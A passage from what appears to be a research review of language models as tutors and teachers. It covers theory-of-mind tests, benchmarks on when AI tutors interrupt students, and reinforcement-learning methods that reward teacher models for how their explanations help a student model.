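The Bayes-optimal calculation describes most models' baseline choices better than the other strategies Harootonian and colleagues tried. They caution that this doesn't prove the models do anything like that calculation. A language model might have learned a complicated set of associations between routes, rewards and good advice. If the associations were good enough, it would choose like a teacher that considers what the student knows, even if nothing inside it represented the student's map. A comparison by BIC can't rule this out, because it only ranks the strategies the researchers included.

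They propose three kinds of test, in addition to limiting the model's resources:

- Researchers could build families of graphs on which shortcuts fail.
- They could separate the size of a reward from how much the student would learn, so that the most eye-catching connection is no longer a good guide to the most useful one.
- They could use students that choose their routes in unfamiliar ways.

The third seems to me the most revealing of these, in the sense that it attacks the inference itself.

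Suppose the teacher reads that a student always avoids the left side of the graph. The student would then skip (5,7) whether or not it knew the connection, so revealing (5,7) would not help. A teacher that reasons about the student would change its advice, while one that relies on learned associations would probably still reveal (5,7).

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, using two stories with the same logic. In one, a character wants fruit and chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every combination of beliefs and preferences about the fruit has an exact counterpart for the films.

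In both versions, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a formula that combines beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to do. But its predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from behavior, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. Its predictions of what a character would do also poorly matched its inferences about what the character believed and wanted.

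A perfect correlation is a strict standard, since a person could reasonably mind a 90-minute wait more than a short walk. Also, Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Still, GPT-4o's scores in the graph task were the most like people's of any model tested, and that task came in only one form. Presenting the same graphs as bus routes or course requirements would be an easy way to test whether the models still teach well when the story changes.

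### Recognizing a belief and using it

Other researchers have distinguished recognizing a mental state (*explicit* theory of mind) from using it to predict or judge behavior (*applied* theory of mind). *SimpleToM* (2024) is a dataset of short stories in which a character lacks some piece of information. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model has to say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what she will do next, and whether doing it would be reasonable.

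*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B recognized the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. The much lower score suggests that the model was mostly predicting what someone who knew the milk was sour would do, rather than what the character, who didn't know, would do.

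Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the model's score for predicting behavior to 63.2%. The knowledge was already available to the model, but the model often didn't use it without prompting. Adding an answered question from a related story worked about as well for predicting behavior (66.0%), but accuracy in judging whether the behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

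The gap also varies by dataset. On a second dataset, it was less than 9 points for all three models Saxena and colleagues studied. On a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

These results are slightly inconsistent with the graph experiment, where stating what the student didn't know made no reliable difference. The results may differ because Llama-3.1-8B was failing at the applied task and had a lot to gain from a reminder, while most of the graph teachers were already giving good advice.

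### Finding out by asking

In the graph task, the teacher is given the evidence about the student. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested what happens when a model has to ask for such information. Their game, MindGames, is about persuasion, but like the graph task it requires choosing which facts to reveal.

A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A. The target is a program that chooses rationally from what it knows, and it answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or wants. It leans toward proposal C and doesn't know four facts about the proposals. If the target dislikes fast technological development, the persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. But if the persuader also reveals the good points of proposal B, the target will choose B.

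When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to discover them, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than the researchers' 10% chance baseline. People asked about everything they needed in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview's 78% suggests that a model that often fails to ask for information may still use it well, but a tutor has to both ask what a learner knows and use the answers.

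In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with the later model o3. It did very well when it could see the target's mental states and no better than chance when it couldn't. They then replaced the program with human targets. o3 out-persuaded the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see the targets' mental states.

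Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people by other means, such as rhetoric, that could not sway the rational program. A tutor might likewise get good results by explaining things clearly and confidently to everyone, so its success with people wouldn't show that it had worked out what any student knew.

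## Deciding when to interrupt a student at work

Unlike the teacher in the graph task, a tutor watching someone work can choose to stay quiet. Koedinger and Aleven named the choice between helping and holding back the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. As *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes it, too much or too little help can impair learning, and the best amount depends on the learner's state.

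*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a benchmark in which a language model acting as teacher watches a student solve a problem and decides whether to interrupt, when, and with what message. The benchmark sets no limit on interruptions, so the teacher can interrupt on every problem.

### The game

The student first solves a problem alone, writing out its reasoning and a final answer. The teacher, which has the reference solution, then reads a replay of the attempt. In the *Standard* condition, the replay reveals 50 characters (roughly eight words) at a time. After each piece, the teacher either waits for more or interrupts with a message. It can interrupt only once, and doing so ends the replay. Teo and colleagues then cut the attempt off there, insert the message and have the student continue to a new answer.

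In the *Oracle* condition, the teacher receives the whole attempt, the final answer and a verdict on whether that answer was right. It uses this hindsight to decide whether to interrupt and, if so, to pick the best place.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They worked on 1,500 problems, 500 each in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Working alone, the student solved 45% of the debugging problems, 70% of the mathematics problems and 14% of the brain teasers. Each teacher was given every problem three times, for a total of 18,000 attempts in each condition.

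### How often and how soon

In the Standard condition, the teachers interrupted 90% of the attempts, on average 18% of the way through. With full information, they interrupted 54%, on average 56% of the way through.

Many of the Standard interruptions came during attempts that would have succeeded. This table gives the percentage of those attempts that each teacher interrupted.

| Teacher | Code debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
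|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 13 | 26 |

Across the three domains, GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded. In debugging, it had seen an average of 52 characters when it interrupted, which means it nearly always did so after the first piece.

One brain teaser shows the word BEETROOT changing into YOURSELF a letter or so at a time, and the solver has to name the advice this gives. The answer is "be true to yourself", which sounds roughly like "beetroot to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted the student half a sentence into its answer, in the middle of the word "BEETROOT". It told the student to read the puzzle's first and last words aloud, then spelled out the phrase the student would hear.

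### What the gap shows about predicting the student

With full information, the teachers interrupted fewer than 3% of the attempts that had succeeded. This shows that the models hold back when they know the answer is right, so their constant interruptions in the Standard condition don't come from a fixed habit of interrupting regardless of what the student does. Because they had been told the result, the low rate isn't evidence that they could predict the student.

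The Standard results don't show that the models predict badly. A teacher that interrupts after 50 characters has almost no evidence about the student's attempt, so its forecasting ability has little effect on the result. Its mistake was not waiting for more evidence, even though waiting carried no penalty. Teo and colleagues' teachers also had no record of the student's past answers, whereas Saha and colleagues' teachers did.

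Without such a record, a teacher can still guess from the problem's difficulty how the student will do. Interrupting at once was a reasonable choice on the brain teasers, where the student failed 86% of the time, but a poor one on the mathematics problems, which the student usually solved.

Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the other teachers on mathematics. It interrupted only 13% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and its overall rate of 37% implies that it interrupted more than 90% of those that would have failed. On average it interrupted 46% of the way through, so it may have been waiting for a wrong step to appear rather than predicting one. It had the same information as the other teachers, so the Standard condition gives a teacher that waits enough information to be selective, at least in mathematics. In debugging, Gemini interrupted 74% of the attempts that would have succeeded,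 perhaps because a teacher with the buggy code and its correction can explain the bug before the student writes anything.

A more direct test would ask the teacher, after each piece of the replay, how likely the student was to succeed. If the forecasts were accurate but the teacher still interrupted students it expected to succeed, it would be failing to use its mental model of the student, much as some models in the theory-of-mind experiments recognized a belief without using it. If the forecasts were inaccurate, the teacher would need a better mental model. INT-BENCH can't distinguish these cases because it records only whether the teacher spoke.

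### What the interruptions did to the answers

Of the Standard interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the other 69% did not change whether the answer was right. More than half of the attempts would have failed without an interruption, so the 5.4% amounts to about one in nine of the attempts that would have succeeded.

The Oracle interruptions were better individually, with a net gain of 30 right answers per 100 interruptions, compared with 20 in the Standard condition, and only 1.2% spoiled a right answer. But there were fewer of them. In 1,000 attempts, the Standard teachers interrupted about 895 times and produced roughly 180 more right answers, while the Oracle teachers interrupted about 540 times and produced roughly 160 more. (The Oracle estimate assumes that the interruptions Teo and colleagues had to leave out,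 mostly because they couldn't find the place the teacher had quoted, would have helped as often as the rest.)

Interrupting nearly everyone worked about as well for immediate accuracy as interrupting selectively, so it is harder to establish that the models "overassist" than the interruption frequencies suggest. The game doesn't penalize interruptions, and the prompt asks the teacher to help the student solve problems "effectively and efficiently", which a model might reasonably take as a reason to speak early. If the roughly 350 extra interruptions per 1,000 attempts are a mistake, it is because they distract the student or take away practice, and the accuracy figures don't measure either.

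Some of the changes may also be due to luck. After an interruption, the student writes a new continuation, and a student that gets a problem right half the time will often change its answer when it tries again. In the Standard condition, where teachers interrupted almost everything, lucky corrections and unlucky mistakes should roughly cancel out. The Oracle teachers interrupted mainly wrong attempts, so luck could help them but would rarely hurt them. Teo and colleagues don't report a control in which the student starts again from the same point without a message.

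Teo and colleagues tested whether the student needed to think after reading the message. In one version, it had to answer immediately. This raised the net gain on debugging problems from 17 to 24 right answers per 100 interruptions and left the gain on brain teasers about the same (27, compared with 30 before). The student did worse without further reasoning only in mathematics. They suggest that the messages often revealed so much of the solution that the student could copy the answer.

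### New problems that need the same skill

A message that gives away the answer can still teach something, as a worked example does. To test for this, Teo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 name the skill each problem required, such as modular arithmetic, and write a new problem that needed the same skill in a different setting. They discarded the new problems that failed a check and used 100 pairs of problems in each domain.

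The student tried each new problem under three conditions: with nothing else shown, with its own unaided attempt at the original problem and the verdict on that attempt, and with the attempt in which the teacher had interrupted. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first condition, in percentage points.

| What the student saw first | Mathematics | Code debugging | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
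| Its unaided attempt | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Its attempt with the teacher's help | −2 | −4 | +4 |

None of these changes reliably improved the results. The teacher's help changed them by at most a point in either direction beyond the effect of the unaided attempt, even though the student was instructed, in the prompt containing that help, to use its teacher's feedback.

Saha and colleagues found a modest transfer of 3.6 points in 2023, but that was after explanations of ten questions rather than one. An effect of that size would be easy to miss here. If one answer in ten changed between two conditions, the standard error on 100 problems would be about 3 points, although averaging over four teachers reduces it somewhat. The results rule out a large benefit from a single interruption, but not a small one.

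Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem to help with another. The test also allowed very little learning, because the student's parameters stayed fixed and it got only one follow-up problem, immediately afterwards. A person, by contrast, might benefit only after practice, or might lose the habit of persisting over months of being interrupted. So the result doesn't show that early help harms learning, though early help often looks bad in the experiment.

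### Fifty people in the teacher's place

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people online to teach the same student, 25 in each condition. Each person watched six attempts at brain teasers from a set of 30, with the solution on the screen. About half had some teaching experience, but this made no clear difference to how often or when they interrupted. The table compares them with the four models on the same 30 brain teasers.

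| | People, Standard | Models, Standard | People, Oracle | Models, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts interrupted | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Average point of interruption | 74% | 24% | 63% | 57% |
| Successful attempts interrupted | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% | 14.3% | 51.2% |

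In the Standard condition, people waited much longer than the models and interrupted less. With full information, people interrupted slightly more often than the models. The models therefore interrupt more than people only when watching an attempt unfold.

People also interrupted for different reasons than the models did. They interrupted 12 of the successful attempts they saw in the Oracle condition, four times to praise or confirm the student's answer. In others they pointed out a flawed step that hadn't affected the result. No model sent a message that only confirmed the student's work. A good tutor might well want to correct bad reasoning that happened to lead to the right answer, even though the models' policy of silence after a right answer looks efficient.

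Human participants revealed less in their messages than the models did. In one riddle, the student had to find a letter that is in "think" but not in "brink", and chose "i". A participant wrote "Brink contains an i. Try again", which identifies the mistake and leaves the student to find the "h". On the BEETROOT puzzle, a participant let the student finish and then suggested saying the phrase aloud, without giving the phrase. Still, about 11% of participants' Standard messages contained the answer, with or without a full explanation, compared with about 20% of the models' messages. GPT-5.2 sorted the messages into these categories, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

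The conditions weren't quite equal for people and models. Stopping to type a message takes a person effort but takes a model none. People could also give feedback after reaching the end of the attempt, which may have raised their average point of interruption. These differences could account for some of the human restraint, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 24% and 74%. The comparison also covers only brain teasers, on which the student usually fails and quick help is easiest to defend.

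### Asking the teacher to hold back

Telling the model to interrupt less is the easiest remedy, but it failed with GPT-5.2. Teo and colleagues added "Only intervene if truly necessary" to the model's prompt for debugging problems, and the model still interrupted every attempt, after an average of 51.5 characters. A longer instruction, which told it to help the student reason independently and to speak only when absolutely necessary, did no better.

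The student's identity made no difference either. GPT-5.2 interrupted every attempt by Llama-3.1-8B, by the larger Qwen3-32B and by another copy of GPT-5.2, each time after about 50 characters. The result therefore isn't specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but this was almost inevitable, because a teacher that interrupts after eight words can't distinguish between students. When GPT-5.2 was shown the attempt one sentence or 300 characters at a time, it still interrupted after the first piece.

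All of these checks used GPT-5.2 on debugging, where it already interrupted 100% of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash initially interrupted a smaller share of attempts and might have interrupted even fewer if asked to hold back.

The checks don't address the larger problem that a simulated student may react to interruption differently from a person. Its prompt required it to incorporate the teacher's message, so it couldn't ignore an unwelcome interruption, and it doesn't lose its train of thought or confidence as a person might. The frequencies describe the teachers' behavior and should hold for similar replays of human work. The effects on answers and transfer were measured on Qwen2.5-7B, and may make interruption look better or worse than it would be for human students.

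### Putting a price on speaking

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model the user's attention, which gives the teacher a reason to hold back. Their simulated user makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some not, and an AI advisor with perfect information chooses whether to speak before each one. The user follows the advice with a probability equal to their current attention. Advice that the user didn't need lowers this attention, and advice that prevents a mistake raises it. The advisor can't observe attention, so it has to infer it from how the user's decisions turn out.

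In the main simulation, each piece of unnecessary advice removes 30% of the user's remaining attention, so three in a row reduce it from 100% to 34%. On an unfamiliar decision, where the user alone is right 30% of the time, advice then raises the chance of a right decision to only about 54%, compared with 100% at full attention. The advisor therefore does better to stay quiet on familiar decisions, so that the user is still paying attention when an unfamiliar one comes up.

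Over 100 simulated decisions, users decided correctly 91% of the time with this strategy, compared with 85% when the advisor always spoke and 77% when it never did. In a broader set of simulations with the same settings, the advantage over always speaking was only 3 points (86.6% versus 83.6%). The advantage disappeared when users were right on familiar decisions only 80% of the time, because the best strategy was then to speak every time. The model assumes that advice is never wrong and that users can tell whether they would have been right without it. Steyvers and Mayer have no human data yet. The simulated users also never learn, so the case for silence here is based on their attention and doesn't account for any benefit from practice.

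Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, trained a tutor to compare speaking with silence. Before it writes anything, their tutor chooses one of six actions, such as repairing the arithmetic, giving a conceptual hint, or accepting the answer and moving on. To value an action a in situation x, they simulate the student's next reply several times, have a language model score its progress as 0, 0.5 or 1, and average the scores to get μ. The *intervention value* is

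IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀)

where a₀ means accepting the answer without help. Suppose the average is 0.75 after a hint and 0.75 after a brief acknowledgment. The student made good progress after the hint, but the hint was worth nothing. This is close to the true utility of an intervention, except that it measures the student's progress on the next reply instead of its confidence in the gold answer.

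By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in Pal and colleagues' annotated tutoring data had no value or did harm. They argue that because annotators can see the solution when they decide what a tutor should say, help always looks justified to them, and a model trained on their choices learns to help constantly. INT-BENCH gives this explanation some support, since its model teachers also had the solution and seldom waited, but its human teachers had the solution too.

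Training weights each intervention by its value, or by zero if the value is negative, and always gives accepting full weight. In the version with a penalty for speaking, an intervention must also be about 28% more probable than acceptance before the tutor chooses it. The researchers tested this version with Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student, on sets of three increasingly hard problems with 20 turns per set. The tutor got the student through all three problems in 56% of sessions, compared with 44% for the best existing method. Its rate of interrupting students who were already right was 3%, compared with 42% to 90% for the existing methods. Removing the penalty changed little, so most of the improvement seems to come from training the tutor to choose its actions.

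A tutor that holds back can let wrong responses pass. When Pal and colleagues tested single problems, the three versions of their tutor had false-acceptance rates of 34% to 39%. One existing tutor had a rate of 13%, but its over-intervention rate was 67%. In the longer sessions, adding an "acceptance verifier" and a "final-answer guard" reduced the unsafe acceptance of wrong final answers to zero. The rate was 29% without the verifier and 3% without the guard. The student had the tutor's help on all three problems, so success on the hardest one isn't evidence of transfer.

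In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues set out to train a coding assistant that writes the routine parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, Empower, cuts existing programs, each at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. The assistant is then trained to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, so it learns to stop when the next step could go several ways.

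In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one with a cap on the length of its suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%). When a language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over ordinary training on the same data.

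Teo and colleagues mention the work by Ellis and colleagues as one possible direction for tutors, but it would need a good deal of adaptation. Ellis and colleagues measured preferences and finished programs, not learning. Their assistant also doesn't model the individual programmer, since it uses a language model to estimate which code is predictable. Lines that are easy for the model to predict may be difficult for a beginner, who may need the practice of writing them.

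*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that a separate layer, which is not a language model, should decide whether the tutor may reveal a solution. For programming exercises, that layer would rely on facts such as whether the student's code compiles and passes its tests. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) instead trains the tutor to balance helping the student against revealing the solution. It measures both how much the student's success improves after a conversation and how often the tutor gives the solution away.

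### Restraint with human learners

Systems that predict when a student needs an unrequested hint are older than language-model tutors. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) describes HelpNeed, which predicts the steps on which a student should get such a hint. Students who received these hints avoided help less and got more appropriate help than a control group. However, the study counts help as appropriate when a student asks for or receives a hint on a step that HelpNeed had flagged, so a system that gives hints on flagged steps will score well on this measure even if HelpNeed flags the wrong steps.

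Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) measured learning directly in a trial reported in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*. They gave 117 adults 35 minutes of calculus practice on paper with GPT-5.6 Sol as the tutor. One group could ask the tutor questions by chat. For a second group, the tutor could also see their written work through a phone camera when they asked a question. For a third group, the tutor watched the page between questions and could speak first.

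That tutor's instructions were much more specific than a request to speak only when necessary. At regular intervals it could point out a clear and consequential error, help a learner who had stayed stuck on the same step, or wait. Waiting was the default, and it was required if the writing was still progressing or the learner hadn't yet had time to use the last hint. A pause alone didn't count as being stuck. The software enforced a quiet period after every message. Under these rules the tutor sent an average of 4.2 unrequested messages per person, and about 80% of its messages were replies to questions. Kotalwar and colleagues didn't compare these rules with a vaguer prompt, so the tutor's restraint may be partly due to the newer model.

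People rated the unrequested help as supportive, and about a third of those who received it wanted it more often. On a test without the tutor, average scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of 9 across all three groups, with no detectable difference between them. The trial could have missed a fairly large difference, since it couldn't detect one smaller than about 0.9 points. People who started with low scores may have gained more when the tutor could speak first, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data and treat it as a hypothesis for a larger study.

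## Training teachers on the student's response

Most of the teachers described so far were ready-made language models prompted with instructions or examples of their student's behavior. The alternative is to train the teacher by rewarding it for how its explanations affect the student.

Researchers train teachers on the student's response using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Torrey and Taylor used for their Pac-Man agents. The teacher writes several explanations of the same question, software scores each one, and training makes the teacher more likely to write explanations like those that scored above the group's average. If the score is based on the student's response, researchers don't have to define a good explanation in advance.

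### Explaining a solution the teacher already has

In ordinary distillation, the large model has usually been trained with rewards for right answers, but the reasoning that leads it to a right answer may be hard for a small model to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) therefore gives the teacher both the question and the solution, so it only has to write the explanation that leads from one to the other.

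The method is still distillation, because the student trains on thousands of explanations and then answers new questions alone. But the teacher's training takes the student into account.

The reward has two parts, both based on the probabilities that a student assigns to *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write.

- The *solution term* measures how likely the student finds the solution after reading the question and the explanation. It is the average log probability of the solution's tokens, plus 0.01 times the lowest of those log probabilities.
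- The *gap term* measures how implausible the explanation looks to a student that has seen only the question. At each token, it compares the teacher's probabilities for what comes next with the student's, using a standard measure of difference called the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The gap term is the average of these differences, plus 0.01 times the largest.

The complete reward is

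reward = solution term − 3 × gap term

The gap term is meant to stop the teacher from scoring well by giving the answer away. Suppose the question is how many sheets of paper a five-page document needs at two pages per sheet. The table compares two possible explanations, using invented numbers and leaving out the small adjustments for the lowest and largest values.

| Explanation | Student's probability of "3" afterwards | Solution term | Gap term | Reward |
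|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two pages fit on a sheet, so divide 5 by 2 and round up." | 80% | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| "The answer is 3." | 99% | −0.01 | 0.40 | −1.21 |

The second explanation scores higher on the solution term alone. But a student that has seen only the question might give "3" a 20% chance where the teacher, which has seen the solution, gives it nearly 100%. The gap at that token is about 1.6, or 0.40 averaged over the four words, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The full reward favors explanations in which each step is one the student might have taken next. This reflects an observation by Zhao and colleagues that students tended to do better with explanations worded like their own.

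Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher on the solution term alone, without the gap term. When given a problem that asks for a program to solve the printing question for any number of pages, this teacher copied out the solution, including its headings and code, and presented that as the explanation. Students trained on this teacher's explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before any training and 49.5% with the full reward.

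The adjustments for the lowest and largest values matter less. Without them, the teacher padded its explanations with repetitive steps, which dilutes the few steps to which the student assigns low probability, and the student's average fell to 47.4%.

### Results with new questions and a new task

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B, and another Qwen model of the same size served as the student for scoring its explanations. The training set had fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the teacher's explanations and compared them with students trained on explanations of the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Other software had cleaned up R1's explanations, but the small teacher's were used unedited.

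The tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH 500 (easier competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

| Student | Trained on explanations from | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nobody | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The 7B teacher | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
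| Qwen2.5-32B | Nobody | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | The 7B teacher | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The small teacher did at least as well as R1, which is almost a hundred times its size, but it is less certain that it did better. AIME has only 30 problems and each student answered them once, so the 3.3-point lead there is a single problem for each student. The comparison is also uneven, because R1 had to solve the problems while the small teacher had the solutions in its prompt.

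Still, these students answered new questions without help, so this result is stronger evidence of transfer than any experiment that put explanations in a prompt. The 32B student is also much larger than its teacher, and larger than the student that scored the explanations.

A separate experiment is evidence that the reward measures how well an explanation teaches. Before the reinforcement learning began, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of every question and ranked them by the reward. They then trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The students' test results followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone produced about 90% of the improvement that R1's explanations did, so much of the benefit can come from just using a student's probabilities to select among drafts.

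The teacher was also tested on a task it had never trained on, the countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 7 + 8 = 29). It explained 16,000 solved problems, and a student trained on these explanations beat the 50.8% scored by a student that had practised the game directly by reinforcement learning. The teacher's explanations are therefore useful on a new task, but it's unclear whether its training made them so, because no student learned countdown from an untrained teacher's explanations of the same solutions.

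### Rewarding the student's gain over working alone

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST* (short for "weak-to-strong transfer"), returned to explanations that the student reads before answering. Their teacher is smaller than its student and doesn't have the solution. It writes instructions for a question, the student answers several times, and the reward is

r = average score with the instructions − average score without them

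where the second average comes from ten unaided attempts. Apart from using scores instead of confidence, this is the true utility of an intervention. Saha and colleagues' teacher had to predict that difference, whereas Ge and colleagues could simply measure it during training. (With the sign reversed, the same reward would train a misleading teacher, much as other researchers have rewarded "provers" for deceiving a verifier.)

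The student's response is measured only during training. Anything the teacher has learned about the student is implicit in its parameters, so nobody can read off which questions it expects the student to get wrong, whereas Saha and colleagues' forecasts showed this directly.

Subtracting the student's unaided score has little effect on training, because the algorithm compares several sets of instructions for the same question, and the unaided score is the same for all of them. Subtracting it therefore leaves the order and spacing of their scores unchanged. The subtraction would matter if the teacher had to decide which questions to explain, but Ge and colleagues' teacher writes instructions for every question, so it learns only what the instructions should say.

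Ge and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations. Two other models scored the student's HH-RLHF replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. In mathematics, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters instructed a student with 7 billion, and on HH-RLHF the teacher had 0.5 billion. They report improvements of 98% on MATH-500, 45% on GSM8K and 134% on HH-RLHF.

These figures are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 79% would count as about 98%. The HH-RLHF figure is hard to interpret because scores from models like these have no natural zero. A student can nearly double its accuracy on MATH-500 only if it starts at about 50% or lower. The main student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is specialized for mathematics and probably starts well above that, so the 98% gain presumably comes from one of the two general-purpose students that Ge and colleagues also tried, Gemma-7B and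 Llama-3-8B. The teacher, a small model also specialized for mathematics, may well have been better at mathematics than either of them.

The Qwen pairs, in which the teacher was a smaller model of the same kind as the student, provide better evidence that weak models can teach strong ones. These students scored higher than with ordinary prompting when they received instructions from the trained teachers, but not when they received instructions from the same teachers before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K was the only case in the study where the method did not beat every alternative.

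Strength alone didn't make a good teacher either. Instructions from GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered scores on GSM8K and HH-RLHF. This is a little surprising, since stronger models' explanations had helped in Saha and colleagues' 2023 work. One difference is that their teachers supplied facts or a first step of working, while the teachers here wrote general instructions.

### Continuing from the student's own reasoning

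A teacher that can solve a problem from scratch may still be poor at rescuing someone else's half-finished solution. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to do this. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher evaluates each token. Training makes the student more likely to produce tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to produce the others. The teacher therefore has to evaluate the student's own text, including its mistakes.

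Their method, Prep-OPD, prepares the teacher in four steps:

1. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, writes a solution to each training problem.
2. Software cuts the solution off at a random point between 15% and 85% of the way through.
3. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, continues from there. It can't delete or rewrite anything, so it has to correct a mistake in what it writes next.
4. The teacher earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't.

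This reward doesn't depend on how the student responds, so the teacher learns about the student only by working with the student's text. The baseline teacher had the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same pool of problems, but always started from the question.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns are for students trained by each teacher and tested alone. "Handoffs" means the teacher could also take over briefly while the student was writing a practice solution.

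| Teacher's preparation | Teacher solves alone | Teacher continues student's work | Student, no handoffs | Student, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Starting from the question | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Continuing from student's work | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Ordinary training made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems but only half a point better at continuing the student's partial solutions, and its students did no better than the original teacher's. Training on the partial solutions produced a teacher that was slightly worse at solving problems but 2.5 points better at continuing the student's work, and its students gained about 2 points. The advantage in continuing was largest when the student had already written most of its solution (60% or 80%).

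The two-point gain is modest but seems to be real. Ma and colleagues repeated the handoff comparison with three random seeds and found differences of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 points. They also tried the prepared teacher with two other distillation methods, and it helped by about 2 points with each.

In a handoff, the teacher takes over when its most likely next word is one like "Wait" or "Actually" and no such word is among the student's five most likely next tokens. At these points, the teacher would stop to reconsider and the student probably wouldn't. The teacher can take over at most twice per solution, for up to 256 tokens each time. Handoffs added 5 to 6 points whichever teacher made them, considerably more than the preparation did. The handoff rule requires the student's probabilities, so a tutor couldn't apply it to a person.

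### One student or students in general?

A trained teacher might have learned to explain well in general, or only to suit the particular student whose responses were used to score it. The simplest test is to have it teach a student that wasn't used in training.

Ma and colleagues reused their prepared teacher with a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, although the teacher had trained only on the 1.7B student's writing. With handoffs, the smaller student reached 30.8%, compared with 29.6% under the teacher trained from the question. This 1.2-point advantage was half as large as the original student's and comes from one run. Part of what the teacher learned may be specific to the 1.7B student, or the smaller student may have been able to absorb less. Preparing a teacher on the smaller student's own writing would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

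That test and the one with Cetin and colleagues' 32B student used only one family of models. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further in *How to Train Your Advisor*, which trains small models to advise commercial ones whose parameters are private. Training with the best commercial models would have been too expensive, so they trained each advisor with a cheap student and then paired it with a much stronger one.

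| Task and measure | Student used in training | Alone | Advised | New student | Alone | Advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax returns, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
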